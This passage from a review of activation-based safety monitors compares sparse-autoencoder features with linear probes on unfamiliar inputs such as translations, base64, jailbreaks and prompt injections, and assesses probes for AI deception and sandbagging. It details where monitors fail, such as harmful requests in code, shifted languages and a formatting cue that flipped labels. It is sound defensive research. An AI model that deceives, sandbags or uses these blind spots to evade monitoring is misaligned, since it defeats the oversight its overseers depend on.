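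The choice of dictionary could explain the different results, although dictionary size probably doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of features made almost no difference to accuracy, with a very slight advantage for smaller dictionaries. The number of features active at once mattered more, and accuracy was higher when more were active. Tyagi saw the same pattern on Gemma-2-9B, where a dictionary of 262,000 features with 259 active per token did worse than one of 16,000 with 408 active. OpenAI's dictionary had only 64 active per token and still did well. Pooling may have compensated, since a feature missing from one token can appear on another.

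The training text could matter more. OpenAI fine-tuned its dictionary on billions of tokens of conversation before using it on conversations, whereas the Gemma Scope dictionaries in the larger study were trained on a base model with general text. In the work on harmful intent described earlier, Smith and colleagues found that training on chat data closed about half the gap to ordinary probes. Tillman and Mossing's monitor also used 1,000 features, about eight times as many as the largest k-sparse probe in the main comparison, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that accuracy usually rises with $k$.

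The effect of the language model itself is harder to assess. GPT-4o is much more capable than Gemma-2-9B and may represent concepts more cleanly, but none of these studies changed only the model while keeping the dictionary method and tasks the same. All the models in the table date from 2024, so the comparisons provide little direct evidence about the much stronger systems of 2026.

Lamsiyah and colleagues are similarly cautious in their survey. They note that Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both examined pooling, so its presence alone can't explain their disagreement. Explaining it would require a comparison that uses the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. They propose an experiment that applies the same feature-selection rules to several dictionaries, includes ordinary probes, and gives every method equal labels and tuning effort. Until someone runs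 it, they advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is already known, and using a dictionary when many questions can share it or when the aim is discovery.

The studies agree much more about changes of language. Gallifant and colleagues found that monitors trained on English had F1 scores 15% to 20% lower on other languages than monitors trained in those languages. They considered this encouraging because much of the signal carried over, but it is a large loss for a monitor that must work in whatever language a user types.

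Newer dictionary designs had not closed the accuracy gap with task-specific probes by the end of 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a k-sparse probe's success shows that the dictionary has found the right concepts, by preventing parts of a dictionary from learning. One version fixes the feature directions $d_i$ at random values and trains only the encoder. Another fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so that chance largely determines which texts activate each feature. The third lets the directions move but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more.

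On real activations, these constrained dictionaries scored 0.69 in sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. On an automatic test of how well descriptions fit the features, the constrained dictionaries scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. Because the results are so close, a high score on either test is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

Every version trained something, so people go too far when they describe this, as they sometimes do, as an untrained dictionary matching a trained one. The third version had considerable freedom. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to rotate by about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the best of that many purely random directions would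 typically reach only about 0.09.

A k-sparse probe uses labels to pick and weight a few of the tens of thousands of features, and much of its accuracy may come from this step rather than from the quality of the dictionary. This matters for monitoring because an engineer who wants to rely on what the features mean has to check their meanings separately.

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that finds concepts without training or labels. It records only whether each entry of an activation is positive or negative, and treats a concept as a set of entries whose signs agree across related words. Starting from "France", it separates a group of words for the country's capital from a group of neighbouring countries. The method found 682,323 concepts at one layer of Qwen 3.5-4B.

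Their AUROC for recognising the words in each group was close to 1, but this was expected because the method had formed the groups from the signs of those same words. For a separate set of hand-picked concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, the AUROC in running text was 0.82 to 0.96 across four models. If single entries carry this much readable information, the usual assumption that they mean nothing on their own is too strong. But recognising a profession is much easier than recognising harmful intent.

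Kantamneni and colleagues left open whether dictionaries do badly because they find the wrong features, or whether even a model's true features would help a probe only slightly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) addresses this by building artificial activations from known features and measuring how well a monitor detects each feature. Ordinary logistic regression reached a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary design.

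A perfect dictionary would have a feature for each of these targets, so the shortfall comes from what the dictionaries failed to learn. The test also covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, which dictionaries usually recover best. The gap could well be larger for rare features, such as those for an unusual kind of attack. But the probes were trained on about 1.6 million labelled activations, far more examples than any safety team will have of a rare danger.

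## The same question asked of unfamiliar inputs

Most comparisons in the previous section tested monitors on texts much like their training examples. A deployed monitor also has to handle languages, jailbreaks and subjects missing from those examples. Many researchers expected dictionary features to have an advantage on these unfamiliar inputs, even if ordinary probes remained more accurate on familiar text.

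### Why features might ignore accidental patterns

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise predicts the label only in the training examples. A spurious correlation predicts it in all text from the same source but fails elsewhere. True signal predicts it in text from any source. Enough training data keeps a probe from learning noise, so how well a monitor works on text from new sources depends on whether it has learned true signal or spurious correlations.

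An ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can pick up many faint accidental patterns, while a probe limited to five features has to rely on whatever separates the examples best. If the features match concepts the model uses, such as danger or violence, those concepts should still apply when the wording changes. Templeton and colleagues saw encouraging signs of this in a feature for security vulnerabilities, which responded both to general discussion of vulnerabilities and to specific flaws in code. They hoped that a dictionary trained on discussions of a danger would also detect real instances of it, but called their observations very preliminary.

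There are also reasons to expect the opposite. An accidental pattern in the training data can have its own clear feature. If every harmless training example ends with "thanks" and no harmful one does, a feature for thanking people separates the classes perfectly, and a sparse probe may well use it. Relying on only a few features also makes losing one more damaging. If an ordinary probe adds up ten equally useful cues and one of them disappears in French, the probe loses a tenth of its separation between harmful and harmless texts, while a monitor that uses only that cue stops working.

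### Translated and encoded prompts

An early result from Anthropic supported the hypothesis. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained one classifier on features and another on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless questions about biological weapons. The training prompts were synthetic. They then translated a set of test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The difference was smaller on the original prompts, so the change of format seems to have favoured the features.

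In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier labeled the ordinary question and a version in text-message shorthand differently. The feature-based classifier correctly labeled both versions harmless.

The researchers asked readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They had also trained their dictionary on far more biology than usual, at 90% of the training mix. They had not tried attention pooling, which they thought might improve both classifiers.

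The result conflicts with the failures in other languages that Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing found. One possible reason is that Anthropic's translated prompts kept the same content, whereas texts that people write in another language may also differ in subject and style. The choice of languages could also matter. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes an experiment in which the features most associated with toxic text were selected separately for each language. Overlap between two languages, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was highest for similar languages, especially European ones, and much lower for distant ones. A monitor trained in English would therefore probably keep more of its useful features in French than in Chinese.

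Translating the text before classifying it may not solve the problem. Gallifant and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers did moderately worse on translated inputs than classifiers trained in the original language.

### New jailbreaks and new disguises

Smith and colleagues tested the hypothesis on their harmful-intent data, which mixed disguised harmful requests with harmless prompts that quoted harmful text. Their unfamiliar test set changed both the source of the prompts and the disguises.

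| | Training set | Unfamiliar test set |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only sound toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and a string of characters optimised to break refusals | Two other published jailbreaks |
| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |
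| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

When Smith and colleagues had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder. An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B still had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Sparse probes with five or more features came close to this on familiar prompts but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. It made little difference whether they selected features by class means or with a penalty on absolute weights. After the chat fine-tuning that closed about half the gap, the best single feature came close to the ordinary probe in some cases.

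The team's test of reconstructions shows why validation on familiar data can mislead. The figures below are the drops in performance, presumably in AUROC, when a probe runs on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the raw activation.

| Dictionary | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss on unfamiliar prompts was 27 times the loss on familiar ones for the original dictionary, and 16 times for the fine-tuned one. The information missing from the reconstruction had little effect on familiar prompts, so an engineer who tested only on those would have concluded that the dictionary kept almost everything the probe needed.

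The ordinary probe's near-perfect score also meant that the experiment could show a disadvantage of using features but hardly an advantage. Ordinary probes often transfer much less well. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained without hard negatives lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data. The contrast may come partly from the training data, since the DeepMind team included hard negatives and removed several accidental formatting differences. The team had found those differences by looking at features. Removing them somewhat favoured the ordinary probe, which would presumably have learned them otherwise, though the team thought simpler methods could have found them too.

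### Why the features did worse

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. It may also be a vague category that depends on the values of the people who label the examples.
- The dictionary may represent the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
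- Accidental patterns may have features as clear as those for the true signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

The team suspects that several of these explanations are true at once. The loss from reconstruction and the poor recovery of known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* both make gaps in the dictionary plausible. Better training could fix distorted or missing concepts, but it would not help if harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, because a sparse probe would then struggle even with a perfect dictionary. Removing features for accidental patterns might help with the last problem, but cleaning the data had already done much the same, and the sparse probes still did worse. By the end, the team was also unsure whether even an ideal dictionary should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar inputs.

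*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that both methods can fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. The problem arises when a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries. Suppose an activation has only two entries, and the model represents a harmful request as $(1, 0)$, ordinary prose as $(0.6, 0.8)$ and computer code as $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The activation for a text with two of these properties is the sum of their vectors. A probe trained to distinguish harmful requests in prose from harmless prose with code has weights proportional to $(2, -1)$.

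| Text | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in prose (training) | $(1.6, 0.8)$ | 2.4 |
| Harmless prose with code (training) | $(0, 1.6)$ | −1.6 |
| Harmful request in code (new) | $(0.4, 0.8)$ | 0 |

The threshold halfway between the training scores is 0.4, so the probe misses the harmful request in code. The probe separates its training examples perfectly, so they don't reveal the problem. In the paper's experiments, sparse autoencoders also failed to recover the underlying concepts. Sparse coding, an older method that solves for the best feature strengths separately for each activation, did recover them, but a monitor would have to do that extra computation for every token.

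### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening, but it alone would not have made them change course. Other groups had reported similar disappointments around the same time in classification, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team reasoned that if dictionaries were a big step forward, convincing examples should be easier to find. It therefore gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

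Despite this decision, Smith and colleagues still expected dictionaries to help with exploring puzzling model behaviour and finding faults in datasets. They said they might return to the research if its main problems became easier to solve. They declined to generalise from their experiment to all unfamiliar inputs, and acknowledged that the experiment may have been very noisy, since many different ways of fine-tuning the dictionary gave results they could not tell apart.

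Later in 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader shift in the team's work, from reverse-engineering models towards problems with measurable results. It recommends trying simple methods first, including probes, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported this approach by citing Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Google DeepMind continued some work on dictionaries and released a second public collection, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025.

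### New subjects

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tried to detect whether a question is answerable, meaning that the model has the information it needs to answer it. This concept takes very different forms in different subjects. Using 2,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, they searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2. The best single features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for an ordinary probe. They then tested the features and the probe on four other datasets.

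| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Result for monitors trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | The final equation contains an undefined variable | Several features and the probe did well |
| IDK | A short passage leaves out the answer | A few features matched the probe |
| Celebrities | It asks the age of an actor with an invented name | A few features did well, the probe did badly |
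| BoolQ | The passage doesn't settle a yes-or-no question | Features did badly |

The workshop version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that the features' transfer ranged from almost random to better than ordinary probes. The researchers knew which features worked on celebrities because they had tested them, but an engineer building a monitor can't easily pick out the features that transfer well, because the choice has to be made before the unfamiliar questions arrive. When the team searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with more than 80% accuracy, but it was often a different one. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

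Ordinary probes were also unreliable. When Heindrich and colleagues trained them on ten different samples of SQuAD questions, the probes had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Small changes in the wording of the prompt template had little effect on either method, so the difficulty came from the new subjects.

The main results use each feature's raw strength, before the sparsity rule is applied, so each single-feature monitor is a linear probe. The experiment therefore mainly compares finding a direction from general text with finding one from labelled questions. Neither method reliably found a direction for answerability in every subject. Applying the sparsity rule left fewer useful features but didn't change the overall result.

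### From synthetic to real text

Bricken and colleagues trained their bioweapons classifiers on synthetic prompts and also tested them on prompts written by people, where dictionary features lost their advantage over raw activations. On Claude 3 Sonnet, classifiers using raw activations did slightly better than those using a dictionary of a million features. On a smaller model, classifiers that used only the last token beat those that took the maximum over the whole prompt, although maximum pooling had worked better on synthetic prompts. The researchers suggest that pooling gave the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt, and so more opportunities to overfit the synthetic data. Training the dictionary on extra biology text helped on every test set except the human-written one.

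Using features did not prevent the classifier from learning accidental patterns either. Requests for academic formatting were more common in harmless training prompts, so the classifier learned to treat them as a sign of harmlessness. When Bricken and colleagues added such a request to harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier labeled almost all of them harmless.

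*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more favourable result. Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents. The report is the developers' own account, co-written by Rakuten staff, and both companies have an interest in the system's success, but its setting is unusually realistic. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the monitors entirely on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, then compared them on real messages.

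The monitors use activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. They label every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The feature monitor uses a dictionary of 32,768 features and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its detection rate held up considerably better on real messages than the rates of monitors that use raw activations. Attention probes did best among the raw-activation monitors, but even after extensive tuning they did worse than the feature monitor. Rakuten deployed the feature monitor.

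Goodfire also prompted language models to find the personal data directly and compared them with the feature monitor. The monitor had an F1 score of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when prompted. The prompted model had no training for the task, and an ordinary probe would probably have beaten it too, so the gap doesn't show how much better features are than raw activations. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed comparably to the monitor when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Ordinary probes on the same small model would offer the same saving.

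A smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, was as good as the feature monitor at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and better at finding at least half of each item. The reasons to use features here are therefore that they beat other activation monitors and that a team can add more monitors to the same model with little extra computation.

Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several possible reasons for it. The difference between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. The dictionary was small for the model, which may have reduced feature splitting. The task was to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Some evidence suggests that language mattered. Features beat raw activations on synthetic Japanese and mixed-language data but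 not on English alone, though the Japanese test used a different version of the model and a different dictionary. The target may also have helped, because a phone number is a much simpler concept than harmful intent and a dictionary is more likely to have suitable features for it.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A single unfamiliar test set can favour one method by chance. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, reduced this risk by combining 105,000 prompts from 17 sources. The prompts included ordinary requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails, documents or tool outputs that an agent reads). Fomin trained a classifier on 16 sources, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every source. An ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in conventional tests but 0.912 on sources left out of its training.

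| Model | Accuracy with raw activations | Accuracy with features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Fomin concludes that the advantage of raw activations is a tendency of the Llama models, not a general law. The details make both parts of the table less decisive. On Llama-3.1-8B, features were more accurate on 9 of the 17 sources, mostly by small margins. They were 37 points less accurate on one large source of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, which accounts for about 5.3 points of the overall 7.3-point difference. Raw activations also had a higher AUROC (0.912 against 0.838).

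The result on Gemma may have more to do with the threshold than with the information in the features. All these accuracies use a fixed threshold of 0.5. Gemma's ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.920 on unseen sources, slightly better than Llama's, so it ranked prompts well even though its accuracy was much lower than Llama's. Its scores had probably shifted relative to the threshold. This is a problem for a monitor in use, but a team could correct much of it with some harmless examples from the new source.

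Fomin also tested whether features avoid accidental patterns. For each of the 50 features with the largest weights, he compared its weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each source. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one source is missing keeps only 3% of its weight, so its usefulness depended on that source. Fomin classed features that kept less than half their weight as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the top features on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Removing the shortcuts on Llama barely changed the AUROC, because other features made up for them.

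A classifier was also better at identifying a prompt's source from features (96.6% accuracy) than from raw activations (89.1%). A dictionary can evidently have clear features for accidental differences between datasets as well as for the concepts a monitor needs.

Changing the model's input can improve transfer without a dictionary. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, extended Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing to 13 datasets and three open models. They appended an instruction to classify the user's message and trained an ordinary probe on the last token. On unseen datasets, AUROC rose by an average of 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B, where AUROC was already high. On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining the labels, worked about as well as using "malicious" and "benign". The descriptive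 labels helped only at very low false-positive rates.

David and Fomin suggest that Gemma represents harmful prompts from different sources along different directions without the instruction, and that the instruction aligns them. In a separate test of transfer to unseen sources, the instruction raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. It also produced smaller gains with attention pooling and other designs that read many tokens, so it does more than compensate for a weak last-token probe.

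### Which changes favour which monitor

| What changes | Features did better | Ordinary probes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Language or encoding | Bricken and colleagues, on translated and encoded prompts | Kantamneni and colleagues, and Tillman and Mossing, from English to other languages |
| Jailbreaks and disguises | None | Smith and colleagues |
| Subject | A few features in Heindrich and colleagues | Compared with most features in the same study |
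| Synthetic to real text | Goodfire | Bricken and colleagues, by a small margin |
| Source dataset | Fomin, on Gemma-3-27B | Fomin, on two Llama models |

The results are consistent only for new jailbreaks, and that row rests on one experiment in which features could have outperformed probes only slightly. Studies contradicted each other on both changes of language and the move from synthetic to real text. They also used different models, dictionaries and pooling rules, and none varied only the type of change. The evidence is too weak for an engineer to choose a method from the type of change alone.

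The successes also give little support to the original hypothesis about small numbers of features. Goodfire's random forest could use 32,768 features, and Fomin's classifier on Gemma used the whole dictionary. Anthropic's classifier used features selected from a large dictionary, usually with many active at once. The clearest successes with single features come from the answerability study, where nobody could have identified the right feature in advance. So when features do transfer better, it may be more because many of them together describe the input usefully than because a few meaningful ones exclude accidental patterns.

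A practical way to choose between the methods for a particular job is to leave each source out of training in turn and test on it. This takes one round of training per source, and with logistic regression each round takes only minutes. The sources need to differ in the ways that real traffic might, because leaving out one of several similar datasets makes transfer look easier than it is.

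## Using a monitor for one behaviour to catch another

Leaving out one source at a time shows whether a monitor can detect the same behaviour in new text. Safety teams also want a monitor to catch behaviour it wasn't trained on, because they can't collect examples of every way a model might misbehave, and the most dangerous ways are probably the hardest to collect. A monitor trained on behaviour that is easy to produce would be much more useful if it also caught behaviour that isn't.

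Most of the evidence concerns deception, a term that covers hiding an illegal trade, failing a test on purpose and inventing a source. If a model represents all of these with one internal state, a probe trained on the easiest case should detect the others, but if it uses separate states, each behaviour may need its own monitor.

### A probe trained on simple facts

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, relies on an internal state that different deceptive behaviours might share. The researchers wanted training examples that differed only in the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), describes the method. The engineer puts the same plain factual statement into the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest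 and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the model's activations on the reply, excluding the last five tokens. Its input therefore includes the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that would show whether the sentence ends truthfully.

The team trained this probe on Llama-3.3-70B using encyclopaedia facts, then tested it on much richer scenarios. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe transferred well to tests such as these, on which Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96.

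Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained probes on sparse autoencoder features. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* summarises their comparison of methods. Logistic regression on raw activations best separated deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception, while the methods performed similarly at separating deceptive replies from honest ones. Most text that a deployed monitor processes is unrelated to deception, so the first result matters more for false alarms.

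The probe also fired on some completely honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues cite later work in which probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play. Such probes may therefore respond to any departure from plain fact, not just lying.

*Probing and Steering* rebuilt the deception probe on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On AI Liar, a set of 54 examples, four of its five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. On Roleplaying, where the model plays a character with a reason to lie, the best probe reached only 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on the larger model. The model's smaller size may partly explain the lower Roleplaying score. But AI Liar also resembles the training data, in that its honest and deceptive versions contain the same reply and differ only in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), whereas in Roleplaying the scenario is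 the same and the replies differ.

That pattern suggests that the probe learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this. Kumar told Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer factual questions falsely, and in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples the model may have given the correct answer anyway. A lie detector should have scored those replies lower, but on the largest model the probe's AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones. The probe could still warn that a model has been instructed to deceive, but when a model deceives its user without being told to, there is no instruction for the probe to detect.

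### Sixteen kinds of deception

To find out which part of the training method matters most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the facts for only 2.5%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and the researchers tried only three layers. However, when they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for almost the same share, 71.0%.

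The researchers then wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, using a 1991 taxonomy that includes white lies, evasion, bluffing, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure. For concealment, they told the model to be open about the basis for its claims in the honest instruction, and to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context in the deceptive one. The facts in the replies stayed the same. They tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets.

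| Probe | How it was chosen | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | In advance | 0.689 |
| One probe for all ten datasets | On held-out examples from three datasets | 0.721 |
| A different targeted probe for each dataset | By its score on that dataset | 0.797 |

The paper's largest reported gain, 0.108, is the difference between the last row and the first. For each dataset, the researchers ran all the targeted probes on the test data and reported the best score. This inflates the gain, because the best score is partly due to luck. On a test set with 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the best of 16 independent useless probes would score about 0.64 on average. The real inflation should be smaller, since most of the datasets are larger and many of the probes give similar scores.

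The paper acknowledges this and calls 0.108 a ceiling that could be reached by knowing the right probe for each dataset. A team that has to pick one probe beforehand can more reasonably expect a gain of around 0.032, as in the second row. That estimate is still rough, because the selection used 50 of the 54 examples in AI Liar. The difference between the two gains also combines the effect of choosing on test data with any real benefit from using a different probe for each kind of deception.

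Two further experiments suggest that some of the benefit is real. In one, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Luck therefore can't explain the whole gain, but the experiment doesn't give a corrected figure for it, and choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples of the type of deception being monitored.

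In the other experiment, they generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds, so the correct match was known in advance. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Many probes did well on several of the test sets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, so the probes evidently also share some general signal.

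The strongest evidence against a universal detector is that the original probe's performance varied so much across datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 when the model had to convince a user of something false, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set where pressure leads the model to misstate facts it knows. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the last figure to 0.697. Yet when the researchers trained and tested on the same dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the examples in nearly every dataset, although some of it may have reflected accidental features of the dataset. The original probe transferred poorly because the direction learned from one kind of deception was wrong for another.

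One example helps explain the score below 0.5. A system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that the original probe may react when a reply doesn't fit the model's assigned role.

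Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and build matching probes. They may not need 16 separate probes, because the 16 kinds fell into four groups when the team grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the same replies. Evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one group, with an average correlation of about 0.85, and fake sources formed a group alone. But a matching probe only helps against deception that somebody has thought of, the limitation a universal detector was meant to remove.

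### Lies with and without an instruction

If a deployed model deceives its user, it may well do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama-3.1-70B. Every scenario contained a fact and a user's question about it. In the instructed version, the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the reply was honest.

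| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |

Probes transferred well in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed deception. Luikham suggests that the traces of spontaneous deception are subtler, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. The judge's labels may also have helped. They didn't follow the wording of the system prompt, so a probe trained on them was less likely to rely on that wording. Either way, a team that wants to catch spontaneous deception should try to collect examples of it, even though instructed examples are much easier to make. The 0.918 in the table is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best for this transfer.

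The directions for the two situations had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications (an angle of about 59 degrees) and 0.44 for omissions (about 64 degrees). Two random directions would have a similarity close to zero, so "deception" in this model consisted of distinct but related states.

Classifiers that identified the kind of deception transferred much worse. One trained on instructed examples recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A monitor may therefore detect that a reply is deceptive but give little help in working out how. The probes were also poor at predicting spontaneous deception before the reply began. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on spontaneous examples had an AUROC of only 0.604.

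Luikham generated both sets of scenarios with the same model, which may have made transfer easier. Kumar tested probes on three datasets that differ more from one another. One contains false answers to factual questions, another contains role-play, and the third comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give without pressure. The table shows the results for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B.

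| Trained on | False answers | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of data, but only the role-play probe transferred at all well to other kinds. On MASK, the probe for false answers gave the honest reply the higher score in 85% of pairs. Reversing its sign would correct the ranking on MASK but make it wrong on the false answers, and nobody could know to reverse it without labels from MASK. Results differed on smaller models. On the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, the role-play probe scored 0.87 on false answers and 0.85 on MASK.

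Kumar also gives a second argument against a single deception direction. A classifier that used only the direction along which the activations vary most had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80 on the false answers, and five such directions were enough to exceed 0.90. This argument is weak because the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that separates honest from deceptive replies. An ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the same data. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence for several directions.

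More varied training data helps a probe handle changes of style. Kumar's probe for false answers on the 27B model fell to a mean AUROC of 0.485 when the model had to reply in one of eight styles, such as pirate speech or sarcasm. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, AUROC on the other four was 0.983. But the second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on those four. The extra data therefore added about 0.06, and the choice of layer probably explains much of the apparent recovery.

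Mixing kinds of lie in the training data has been less successful. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The mixture did not give the best result on any of the test sets. The best training data varied with the test set and the layer.

### One broad label

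A team can train a probe to detect a broad property of the situation rather than a state shared by every kind of deception. McKenzie and colleagues did this by labelling situations as high-stakes or not. Their training prompts covered dozens of topics, from pets to espionage, and many reasons why a situation might be serious, including financial loss, permanent harm and a user's emotional vulnerability. A probe therefore had to detect something common to situations as different as a failing dam and a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea.

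They tested it on six datasets that differ in content, length and format.

| Test dataset | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations that include harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
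| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

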